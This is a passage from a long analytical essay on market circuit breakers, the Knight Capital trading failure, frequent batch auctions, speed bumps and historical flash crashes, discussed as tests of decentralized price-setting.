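The most striking evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main index of large companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when it reached the second only a couple of minutes after trading resumed. Regulators then dropped the rule. After a 5% fall, investors had a strong reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of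 two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one of its measures, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Chen argues that volatile markets need wider thresholds, and China's were tighter than those in the United States.

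*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), by contrast, found that trading in individual shares tended to calm down as their prices approached the daily limits. A price limit still allows trades at the limit price, so investors have less reason to fear being unable to trade. This suggests that the strength of the magnet effect depends on how long and how completely a halt stops people from trading. If so, a pause of a few seconds should produce little magnet effect.

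The US market-wide breaker had stopped trading only once, on 27 October 1997, before the pandemic set it off on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Three of the 2020 halts came within minutes of the opening. Two studies from the industry that runs the system examined these halts. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders tended to hold back as the halts approached, the opposite of a magnet effect. The exchanges' own study, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

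*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Volatility and bid-ask spreads rose just after trading resumed, but volume also increased and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares, which is some evidence that a pause can bring in buyers. The pause did not change the bad news, and the S&P 500 still closed down 12% on 16 March. Chen saw no obvious signs of the market malfunctioning as it neared the threshold, and suggested it would probably have been fine without the halts.

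The S&P 500 also fell hard on 5 November 2026, closing down 4.36%, its largest fall since April 2025, but this time trading was not halted. The index's low for the day was 7,350, about 200 points above the first threshold, according to figures in the Japanese news report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Investors had reasons to sell, including worries that expensive borrowing would slow the construction of AI data centers and that the Democrats' election victories two days earlier could lead governments to pause it, according to *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Nvidia was down 8.7% in the early afternoon.

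The fall took hours and the index ended the day close to its low, whereas in 2010 the market lost and recovered most of the ground within half an hour. Neither article reports a breakdown in trading. A 4% threshold would have shut the market while investors were working out what the news meant for share prices.

Using a trigger other than the size of the fall could help avoid halting a market that is working. Chen recommends looking for more direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a model, that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. CME's Stop Logic already did something similar in 2010 by testing whether the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders. Traders could not see how close that trigger was, so they had little chance to sell ahead of it. But a trigger that investors cannot observe is harder to plan for than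 a simple public threshold.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A circuit breaker acts only after orders have reached the market and moved prices. A check inside the firm that sends the orders can act sooner. The standard example of what happens without such a check is Knight Capital, a broker that in 2012 accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

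Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

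In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a NYSE program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, 212 small customer orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. An order for 100 shares should have stopped once 100 had traded, but the server kept sending more orders because it no longer counted the shares it had traded.

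In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks, and it lost more than $460 million. Other investors were also affected because they got wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades.

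People at Knight noticed the problem when the market opened. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected trades the firm could not match to customers' orders, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the error while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

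Trade cancellations did little to reduce Knight's loss. Because so many stocks were involved, the 30% threshold applied, and exchanges canceled trades in only six of them. The other trades stood, which kept Knight from passing its loss on to the people it had traded with.

### Limits before an order leaves

Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second if it had blocked new orders automatically. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 41 seconds and, if losses had grown in proportion to the positions, kept the loss to around $7 million.

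In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a market access rule requiring such pre-trade limits. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is outside reasonable limits, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

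Limiting the size of each order would not have been enough at Knight, because the individual orders were small. The router needed a check on their total, such as comparing the shares it sent out to trade with the shares customers had ordered. It also needed a kill switch, which cuts a system off from the market and, in many designs, cancels its waiting orders. The law firm WilmerHale draws this lesson in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* and lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. A person can operate a kill switch, but Knight's staff had poor information and no instructions about when to disconnect, and an automatic trigger would not have depended on the staff.

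Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them. Ten months earlier, leftover test data in another system had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems had similar gaps.

These controls can also remove liquidity. If a kill switch disconnects a market maker in a falling market, the other firms lose a buyer. Many of the firms that stopped trading on 6 May 2010 did so because of automatic limits in their own systems. A control that sells off a firm's holdings adds to the fall, as the stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, whereas one that only blocks new orders leaves those holdings alone.

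Pre-trade limits would probably not have stopped the sell program that preceded the 2010 crash. The program sent hundreds of small orders for a client that could afford them and intended to place them, so each order would have looked normal to the broker's systems. The danger of these orders depended on how many buyers were left in the E-mini's order book, and limits on the client's own trading would not have measured that.

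## Frequent batch auctions and speed bumps

A frequent batch auction would change every trade, unlike a circuit breaker, which leaves ordinary trading alone. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at one price, instead of processing them one at a time. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who proposed the design to stop latency arbitrage, suggested an interval of a second or even a tenth of a second. Some exchanges have kept continuous trading and added a speed bump, a small deliberate delay on incoming orders.

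### One auction, step by step

An exchange with an interval of 100 milliseconds would repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. Collect orders until the interval ends. Traders can change or cancel their orders, and nobody sees anyone else's new orders.
2. For each price, add up the shares that buyers would take and the shares that sellers would supply.
3. Find the price where supply meets demand. Everyone who trades gets this price. If no buyer will pay what any seller asks, nothing trades.
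4. If one side wants to trade more than the other can match, ration the orders priced exactly at the auction price. Orders left over from earlier intervals go first, and those from the latest interval share the rest in proportion to their size.
5. Publish the price, the volume and the unfilled orders, and carry those orders into the next auction.

Suppose six orders arrive in the same interval.

| Order | Side | Shares | Worst acceptable price |
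|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | 300 | $40.03 |
| B | Buy | 300 | $40.01 |
| C | Buy | 100 | $40.01 |
| D | Sell | 200 | $39.98 |
| E | Sell | 200 | $40.01 |
| F | Sell | 300 | $40.03 |

The exchange adds them up at each price.

| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 700 | 200 | 200 |
| $40.01 | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| $40.02 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| $40.03 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

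The auction price is $40.01, and 400 shares trade. D and E sell everything they offered. A was willing to pay more than $40.01, so A gets all 300 shares it asked for, which leaves 100 for B and C. B asked for three times as many as C, so B gets 75 and C gets 25. The rest of B's and C's orders and all of F's go into the next auction.

In continuous trading, the result would depend on whose order arrived first. If D's order arrived first and A's second, they would trade at $39.98. In the auction they trade at $40.01 whatever the sequence, so arriving first within the interval gives no advantage.

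### Why a head start is worth less

In the earlier example of sniping, nine rivals raced to buy a market maker's 100 shares of SPY at $115.01 after a jump in the E-mini made them worth $115.10. Now suppose SPY trades in auctions every 100 milliseconds and the news arrives 40 milliseconds into an interval. The market maker has 60 milliseconds to cancel the old offer before the auction, which is ample time for a computer, so the rivals can't snipe it.

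A faster rival can profit only if the news comes so close to the end of the interval that the rival's order arrives in time and the market maker's cancellation doesn't. If the rival is 0.1 milliseconds faster, the news must fall within a particular 0.1 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond interval, which happens in one jump in a thousand. In general, a lead of δ matters in a share δ/τ of jumps, where τ is now the length of the interval. Spread Networks' cable is about 2.5 milliseconds slower than the best microwave link, so a market maker using the cable would be exposed in about 2.5% of jumps.

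Even then, the rivals have to compete on price. If all nine see the news in time, they want 900 shares between them and only 100 are for sale. A firm that bids $115.05 loses to one that bids $115.06, so the rivals bid the price up close to $115.10. The market maker then sells at about what the shares are worth. Only a rival who got the news before everyone else could still buy at $115.01.

Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that this protection would deepen the order book as well as narrow the spread. In this example, a market maker who offers 1,000 shares in a continuous market loses $90 to a sniper, ten times as much as one who offers 100. But few investors want 1,000 shares at once, so the larger offer doesn't earn ten times as much from them. Market makers therefore keep their offers small.

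### Objections to batching

With a 100-millisecond interval, an order that arrives at a random moment waits 50 milliseconds on average. A pension fund that spreads a purchase over several hours would hardly notice. But waits of many seconds seem to harm the market. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used to trade by batch auction, cut its interval from 25 seconds to five in four steps between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the cuts improved the market overall.

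Batching also makes hedging harder. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that traders have to wait for the auction to learn whether they have traded. A market maker who hopes to buy SPY and sell the E-mini against it cannot know how many futures to sell until the SPY auction is over, and the futures price may have moved by then. That risk is small over a tenth of a second and grows with the time between auctions. Running both auctions at once would not remove the risk, because one order might trade and the other might not.

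Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers in continuous markets, also warns that allocating shares in proportion to order size encourages traders to submit larger orders than they want. If B had asked for 900 shares in the example above, B would have received 90 of the last 100. But if there had been more sellers, B might have had to buy all 900, and that risk limits how much traders would inflate their orders.

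Traders in batch auctions would probably still race to send their orders at the last moment, since whoever decides latest knows most. But the race is profitable only when news arrives in those last moments, and firms that make the deadline still have to outbid each other. This reasoning fails if the interval between auctions is too short. With auctions every millisecond, a lead of 0.1 milliseconds would matter in one price jump out of ten.

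It is less clear how one exchange with batch auctions would fare among continuous ones. Prices elsewhere would keep moving during each interval, so the latest auction price would often be out of date. Traders in a hurry would go to the continuous exchanges. But market makers who no longer fear sniping could offer better prices in the auction, which might attract everyone who can wait a tenth of a second.

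### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, expect traders to move to the exchange with better prices. Traders can easily switch between US exchanges because the same shares trade on all of them. In their model, a single exchange that adopted batch auctions would therefore gain business, and it could charge higher fees because it would save its customers the cost of sniping. However, what would happen afterward could deter an exchange from making the change.

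US stock exchanges earn very little from trading itself. In 2015 the average fee was about $0.0001 a share for each side, or one cent on a 100-share trade. The three main exchange groups earned far more by selling fast data feeds and co-location for customers' computers. These brought in $675 to $790 million in 2015 and, by the economists' estimate, $1.3 to $1.5 billion in 2022. Competition does not push these prices down as it does trading fees, because only Nasdaq can sell a faster connection to Nasdaq.

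If one exchange succeeded with batch auctions, others could copy it. Competition would drive trading fees back down, few firms would still pay for speed, and all the exchanges would earn less than they do now. In the model, exchanges can stay with continuous trading without any formal agreement, because each knows that its gain from switching would last only until the others followed.

A regulator could require batch auctions, but Budish and colleagues think a smaller intervention might be enough. The regulator could give the first exchange that switches a limited period in which no other exchange may copy it, or reduce the cost and risk of starting a new exchange. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said in 2014 that she was wary of rules that prescribe a trading speed but open to batch auctions that exchanges chose for themselves.

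This explanation depends on batch auctions being better for investors. If they are not, exchanges have a simpler reason to avoid them. The best evidence on whether they are better comes from a market that stopped using them.

### Taiwan switches to continuous trading

Until 2020, Taiwan had the only large stock exchange that traded mainly by batch auction. The exchange held an auction every five seconds, and after each one it published the five best buy prices and five best sell prices among the unfilled orders. It switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give people more information before they traded.

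The switch came in the middle of the pandemic sell-off, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, matched Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea and measured how much more the Taiwanese shares had changed. Citadel Securities made a rougher comparison with Hong Kong and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

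| After the switch to continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Periods compared | November 2019–January 2020 and May–July 2020 | One year on each side of the switch |
| Bid-ask spread | 13.3% wider | Narrower, by an indirect estimate |
| Depth | 3.4% lower at the best prices (weak evidence) | More than doubled over five price levels |
| Volatility | 5.4% higher | 18% lower |
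| Trading volume | 5.8% higher | 15% higher |

Several of Citadel Securities' figures are weaker than they look. Taiwan's volatility fell by only about 5.5%, and the rest of the 18% drop the firm reports comes from assuming that volatility would otherwise have risen as Hong Kong's did. An auction has no quoted spread, so the firm used two-minute volatility as a stand-in, and the narrower spread it reports largely repeats the volatility finding. The firm calculated a 15% gain in volume by subtracting Hong Kong's 80% rise from Taiwan's 95% rise, but Taiwan's volume grew by about 8% relative to Hong Kong's.

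The increase in depth is harder to dismiss, because depth in Hong Kong hardly changed over the same period. It is also compatible with the Korean comparison, which covered only the best prices. Continuous trading may have left slightly fewer shares on offer at the best price and many more a little further away, which would benefit large investors.

Indriawan and colleagues also split the cost of trading into two parts. Market makers' losses from prices moving against them within 15 seconds of a trade rose by 36%, as the theory of sniping predicts. The remainder, which covers market makers' profits and the expense of holding shares, fell by 11%. That fits the objection that market makers can manage their holdings more cheaply when they trade continuously. The rise in losses outweighed the savings, and investors paid about 5% more per trade. In the least-traded third of the shares, the two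 effects canceled out. Prices did not clearly become more or less efficient.

The Korean comparison is the more careful of the two, and it favors batching by a small margin. It also concerns a five-second interval, 50 times as long as the 100 milliseconds in the example above. A shorter interval would make hedging easier and still prevent most sniping, so it might do better than Taiwan's auctions did. No exchange the size of Taiwan's has tried a shorter interval for all its trading.

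### Europe's periodic auctions

European exchanges run much faster batch auctions, usually called periodic auctions, alongside their continuous markets. These made up 7.9% of European share trading in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier, according to Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026). Cboe, an exchange operator, handles about four-fifths of this trading. But periodic auctions lost about one percentage point of market share in August 2026 alone, according to Rosenblatt's *European Securities Volumes* (2026).

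These auctions differ from the original proposal. According to Markets Media, traders can trigger them, so they don't run on a fixed schedule. An article in The TRADE by an auction operator describes an interval of random length, during which the exchange displays the likely price and volume. The random ending makes it harder to time a last-moment order, but the display reveals information that a sealed auction would hide.

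Ravi Jagannathan points out in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (2019) that many of the auctions also take their permitted price range from the best quotes on continuous markets. They therefore rely on trading in those markets to establish what a share is worth. Their success shows that a batch auction can attract customers alongside continuous exchanges, as the model of exchange competition predicts, but it doesn't show that a market could do without continuous trading.

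Periodic auctions gained some of their customers because regulators restricted the alternatives. The *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* from AFME, a trade association for banks, notes that periodic auctions grew as a new EU limit reduced trading in dark pools. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2023) uses earlier restrictions on dark trading to measure the effects of such a shift. It finds that as trading moved into periodic auctions, market makers lost less to better-informed traders, but liquidity declined and prices became less informative. The restrictions may have caused part of that decline, because they removed a way of trading that some investors preferred.

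In the United States, Cboe offers periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges, alongside the exchange's continuous order book. Cboe's *Market Metrics that Matter* (2026) reports strong demand for the auctions.

### Laboratory markets and blockchains

A laboratory experiment can compare batch auctions with continuous trading without interference from a pandemic or a change in the law. Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas ran one in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2020). Participants traded in an artificial market where they could pay for a faster connection to the exchange. Under batch auctions, they spent less on speed and sniped less, trading cost investors less, and sudden shocks disturbed the market less.

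The experiment closely followed the model behind the proposal. The experimenters supplied the news and the investors' orders, and everyone could see what the asset was worth. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the incentives as Budish, Cramton and Shim expected, but it can't show how market makers would cope with hedging across several markets or with sellers who know more than they do.

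Some crypto traders already use batch auctions, mainly to prevent sandwich attacks. On many blockchains, anyone can see an order before it goes through. An attacker who sees a large order to buy a coin buys some first, waits for the large order to push up the price, and then sells. CoW Protocol, a trading system on the Ethereum blockchain, groups orders and gives those for the same pair of coins the same price, so a trader gains nothing by buying just ahead of someone else in the group.

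Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch (2023) studied a related design in *Arbitrageurs' Profits, LVR, and Sandwich Attacks*. They used prices from Binance to simulate a pool of coins that trades only in batches. For most of the 11 pairs of coins they examined, people who supplied coins to the pool would have earned slightly more than on Uniswap, a leading exchange without batching. Blockchains already process transactions in groups, so batching adds little delay for their users. It would add more on a stock exchange that handles orders continuously.

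### Speed bumps

IEX, a US stock exchange, sends every incoming order through a coil of optical fiber about 38 miles long, which delays it by 350 microseconds. This delay alone should not protect the market maker from snipers, because it holds up the market maker's cancellation and the snipers' orders equally, so they arrive in the same sequence.

The delay works because IEX can adjust the prices of orders on its own exchange without waiting. Many investors use pegged orders, whose price the exchange adjusts to follow the best quotes elsewhere. Suppose a fund has a pegged order to buy at $40.00 and prices on other exchanges drop to $39.95. A sniper sends an order to sell to the fund at $40.00. While that order travels through the coil, IEX's computers receive the new prices and lower the fund's bid. An ordinary order isn't protected in this way because its owner has to cancel it, and the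 cancellation is delayed too.

In 2020 the SEC let IEX extend the idea to a new kind of displayed order, which the exchange moves to a safer price when its formula predicts that quotes are about to change. Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the SEC in 2022. In 2026 another appeals court rejected Citadel's petition against IEX's plan for an options exchange with a speed bump.

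An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade immediately and lets cancellations through without delay. The market maker in the SPY example could then cancel before any of the nine rivals reached its quote, provided the delay was longer than their lead. Baldauf and Mollner showed in a model that this can eliminate latency arbitrage without batching.

An asymmetric speed bump also lets market makers cancel quotes for reasons other than avoiding sniping. Suppose a pension fund wants 1,000 shares and sends orders to five exchanges, one of which has such a speed bump. The market maker there sees the fund's purchases on the other four, guesses that the price will rise, and cancels its quote while the speed bump is still delaying the fund's order. The fund was not sniping, but it gets fewer shares than were quoted when it sent its orders.

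The evidence from Canada is divided on how much this matters. In 2015 the exchange TSX Alpha began to delay most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted large enough orders that only add to the book. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen and colleagues, found that market makers on Alpha avoided losses by canceling their orders in time, while trading became more expensive across the whole market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by researchers at the Bank of Canada and Canada's market regulator, found no evidence that market-wide trading costs had changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

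Speed bumps may do less than batch auctions to slow the race for speed. In *Do Speed Bumps Curb Low-Latency Investment?*, Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican (2021) ran an experiment in which participants competed for arbitrage profits by buying speed. An asymmetric speed bump reduced their spending on speed by only about 20%, and a symmetric one made no difference. The symmetric version had no pegged orders, so the result does not apply to IEX's main protection.

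US regulators have so far been more willing to accept an equal delay with automatic repricing than a delay for one side only. In February 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe's plan to delay orders on its EDGA exchange by up to four milliseconds if they would trade immediately, because Cboe had not shown that the plan would avoid unfair discrimination between traders.

### Would batching prevent flash crashes?

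Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC that batch auctions should make mini flash crashes less likely, because market makers would keep more orders in the book. They also expected fewer technical failures. Exchanges would have a fixed time to process each batch, which should prevent backlogs, and trading firms would no longer be tempted to leave out safety checks to save a few microseconds. These are reasonable predictions from their model, although it does not include crashes.

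Batching could also slow a chain of stop-loss orders. In the E-mini's last plunge on 6 May 2010, such orders pushed the price down six points in five milliseconds. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a stop-loss order triggered by one auction could not have traded until the next, so algorithms would have had time to send buy orders in between. But the E-mini had already been falling steeply for four minutes, or about 2,400 such auctions. Batching would not have brought in buyers who were absent that whole time, or raised the limits on what high-frequency traders could hold.

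Jagannathan tested different auction intervals on two real crashes. He took every order for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006, including 19 and 22 May, when the price fell and recovered by more than 3% within 15 minutes. He then replayed the orders and cancellations through batch auctions. Prices followed almost the same path as in reality with an auction every second, but the crashes were milder with one every minute.

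| Gap between the day's high and low | 19 May 2006 | 22 May 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | 15% | 23% |
| One-minute auctions | 11% | 12% |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because a market that sets one price a minute has fewer chances to record an extreme one. But the replay also left more unfilled orders in the book before the second crash. Jagannathan explains why with an example like this. One seller offers 100 shares at $39 and another offers 500 at $40. One buyer wants 100 shares at $39 and another wants 500 at $40. In continuous trading, the two $39 orders may trade first and the two $40 orders next, which empties the book. An auction sells 500 shares at $40 and leaves the $39 buyer waiting. If somebody then has to sell 100 shares in a panic, the auction market still has a bid at $39, while the next bid in the continuous market might be one cent.

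Longer intervals have drawbacks. Trading volume fell by about 20% with one-minute auctions. Short-term traders, who had ended each day with holdings of 4% of their volume or less, would have been left with 9 to 17%. They would surely have traded differently to avoid this, but the replay holds everyone's orders fixed, so it cannot show how they would have adapted or whether market makers would have stayed. Trading in India in 2006 was also much slower than in the E-mini in 2010, so the test provides little evidence about crashes that algorithms complete within milliseconds.

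An interval short enough to suit market makers may be too short to help in a crash. Jagannathan suggests that exchanges could vary the interval with market conditions, such as the depth of the order book. An exchange might hold an auction every 100 milliseconds on a normal day and every five seconds when buy orders run low. The longer interval would work much like the pause and auction that CME used in 2010.

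## What the episodes are taken to show about decentralized order

Most of the prices that collapsed on 6 May 2010 returned to ordinary levels within half an hour, and people disagree about why. Some credit the traders who bought at low prices, some the exchange that paused trading, and others think it was luck. The answer matters for Hayek's argument because he expected people acting on prices to correct each other's mistakes with nobody in charge.

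### Buyers who came back

The case that the market repaired itself rests on who did the buying. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"?*, describe investors who bought once some shares had become "stupid cheap", which brought prices back in line with what the companies were worth. No official told them to buy or what to pay. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from a trade group for US securities firms, likewise describes traders who paused, checked their data and were trading most securities at sensible prices by 3:00 p.m. It adds that over 98% of shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price.

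Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", and over half an hour they did. But people who sold at the bottom didn't get their shares back when prices recovered. The recovery may also have depended on the time of day, as Cliff and Northrop argued in *The global financial markets*, a review for the British government that said the financial system "dodged a bullet". If the plunge had come just before the stock market closed at 4:00 p.m., they argued, New York would have ended the day with a huge, unexplained loss while investors were already afraid that Greece would default. Traders in Tokyo would then have sold, followed by traders in London and the rest of Europe.

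Their scenario assumes that nothing would have changed in the four hours between New York's close and Tokyo's opening. But the E-mini trades almost around the clock, so bargain hunters could have pushed its price back up that evening, and Accenture was obviously worth more than a cent. The scenario can't be tested directly, but in two earlier crashes the market closed before prices had recovered.

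### 1962 and 1987

On 28 May 1962, when people did all the trading, the Dow fell 34.95 points, or 5.7%, to 576.93, its steepest loss in points since 1929 (Associated Press, *Blue Chips Take Beating In Unloading*, 29 May 1962). In *Back to the Future*, Zweig (2010) calls it a forgotten flash crash and reports that IBM's shares dropped from $375 to $365 (2.7%) within two minutes at about 2:48 p.m. and were at $355 by 3:17. In 2010 the E-mini took four minutes to fall about 3%, although an index normally moves less than a single share.

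Investors in 1962 also saw old prices. By the close at 3:30 p.m., the ticker tape, which printed trades in brokers' offices, was an hour and nine minutes late, so it showed prices from about 2:20, before IBM's plunge had begun. In the delay model, people who trade slowly on hour-old prices can overshoot as badly as computers that trade quickly on prices a few seconds old.

The market makers of the time, called specialists, had a legal duty to keep trading orderly, but the SEC concluded that IBM's specialist never bought enough to slow the fall. According to Time's *Wall Street* (1963), one specialist told the SEC's investigators that people in the profession "get frightened". *The Market* (1962), a Council of Economic Advisers memo to President Kennedy on the day of the crash, reported a trader's view that disappointing economic news had started the selling, while momentum and lost confidence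 in share prices kept it going. On this account, what triggered the crash was different from what amplified it, even without computers.

Prices kept falling on Tuesday morning. Shortly after noon buyers took over, and the Dow regained 27 of the 35 points it had lost (Lottman, *Stock Market Recovers After Monday's Losses*). At the next session it closed at 613.36, above its level before the crash (The Press, *Recovery In Wall Street Continues*, 1962). A bad close had delayed the recovery but did not set off a worldwide collapse.

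The crash of 19 October 1987 gives more support to Cliff and Northrop's fear. The Dow fell 22.6% that day, and the Tokyo market fell about 15% the next. Many large investors tried to limit losses with portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell. Computers worked out how much to sell, but the selling took hours, not milliseconds. The presidential task force that investigated the crash (Brady, Cotting and colleagues, 1988) treated stocks, index futures and options as one market. On the morning after the crash, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow regained more than half its loss in two days, then fell again and did not return to its pre-crash level until early 1989.

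| | 28 May 1962 | 19 October 1987 | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who traded | People | People, some following computer calculations | Mostly algorithms |
| Size of the fall | Dow down 5.7% on the day | Dow down 22.6% on the day | E-mini down 5.1% in under 14 minutes |
| Time to regain the level before the plunge | Two trading days | More than a year | About 23 minutes from the low |

Markets can crash without fast machines. The comparison can't show whether machines make crashes more or less likely, because it covers three events with different causes. The recovery after 1987 may have been slow because investors had good reasons to think shares were worth less.

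But some things were new in 2010. In the speech *The race to zero*, Haldane (2011), a Bank of England official, granted that history is full of sharp falls but argued that this one was different. The whole sequence took minutes instead of days, and the recovery was as fast as the fall. Some trades also took place at prices that no person would knowingly have accepted. The exchanges' computers matched sell orders with stub quotes because nobody had programmed them to refuse, whereas a floor broker in 1962 would almost certainly have refused to sell IBM for a cent.

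### What the safeguards did

A rival explanation is that the recovery came from safeguards people had designed beforehand. Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall, in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, place the turning point just after CME's automatic pause, when firms began to see low prices as an opportunity and switched their trading systems back on. The timing fits this explanation, but the pause covered only futures, and some shares kept falling for more than two minutes afterward.

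Safeguards may also have done some harm. Lee and colleagues point out that the five-second pause cut the link between futures and shares. They think halts that began at different times in different markets may have made the crash worse. In their earlier simulations, changing the rules during trading usually caused more disruption than it resolved, both when the new rules took effect and when the old ones returned.

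The trade cancellations that evening cannot have helped to stop the fall, because prices had recovered hours before. They moved losses from one group of traders to another. Cliff and Northrop report that many people thought the exchanges were making up rules after the fact. Some traders were left with large losses, and others lost large profits. The turmoil had also spread to currencies, where every trade stood because nobody had the power to cancel it.

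Even if the pause helped, it was very different from the central planning that Hayek opposed. A planning board would have had to know what 500 companies were worth, while CME only needed a program that could detect from the order book when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to be triggered. CME did not set a price or buy anything. Traders still had to find the right price themselves, and the pause, which the exchange had arranged in advance, gave them the time they needed to do it.

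### Faulty rules

Budish, Cramton and Shim blame continuous trading, not the traders or their speed. They expect the same self-interested traders to produce better prices in a batch auction. If they are right, decentralized order works as long as the exchange has good rules.

This fits the race for speed and the penny trades, which both depended on particular rules. It fits the E-mini's 5% fall less well, because batch auctions would not have brought in the missing buyers.

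Lee and colleagues blame inconsistent rules too, but they also blame too many trading strategies responding to the same information in similar ways. In their earlier simulations, the market broke down once the share of traders following systematic strategies, such as buying when prices rise and selling when they fall, passed a threshold somewhere between 60 and 80%. Nearly all the orders were then on one side of the book, and a new way of matching orders can't help much if everybody wants to sell.

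Regulators also looked for better rules after the 1962 crash. According to Time, the SEC wanted specialists to hold more capital and to buy when prices were falling, and it proposed banning short selling in periods of general distress. The market had crashed even though specialists already had a duty to keep it orderly and trading was far less scattered than in 2010.

### Failures that nobody intends

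Cliff and Northrop call the 2010 crash a "normal failure". The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) examined disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. There, a pump shut down, a valve then stuck, and a misleading indicator hid the problem from the operators. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways people can't follow as they happen and are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in.

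Cliff and Northrop use London's Millennium Bridge to show how a system can fail even when each part works. The footbridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. The bridge was stable when empty, and the people on it were just walking. Similarly, the official report on the 2010 crash did not name a software bug as a cause. Financial markets are harder to test than a bridge because separate firms build and change their own programs and no one is responsible for the whole.

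Computers make this kind of failure faster. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the financial system* quotes Andrei Kirilenko and Andrew Lo's extension of Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong "will go wrong faster and bigger when computers are involved". The record since 1962 supports "faster" but not "bigger", since the largest one-day fall of the three episodes came in 1987.

Clearfield and Weatherall go further and compare the market to a sandpile. Grains fall on it one at a time, and eventually one starts an avalanche, though it is no different from the others. On this view, it is pointless to argue whether Waddell & Reed or Sarao caused the crash, because almost anything could have. This overstates the case, because Waddell & Reed had earlier made a sale of the same size more slowly without causing a crash, which suggests that the pace of selling mattered as well as the state of the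 market.

The idea of a normal failure is also hard to prove wrong, because it fits a crash every year as well as it fits one every thirty years. For the same reason, an exchange can't use it to decide how much to spend on prevention. It is more useful for deciding what to change. Price bands and pauses loosen the coupling between one trade and the next. But arbitrage is a form of coupling too, and when pauses interrupted it in August 2015, some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

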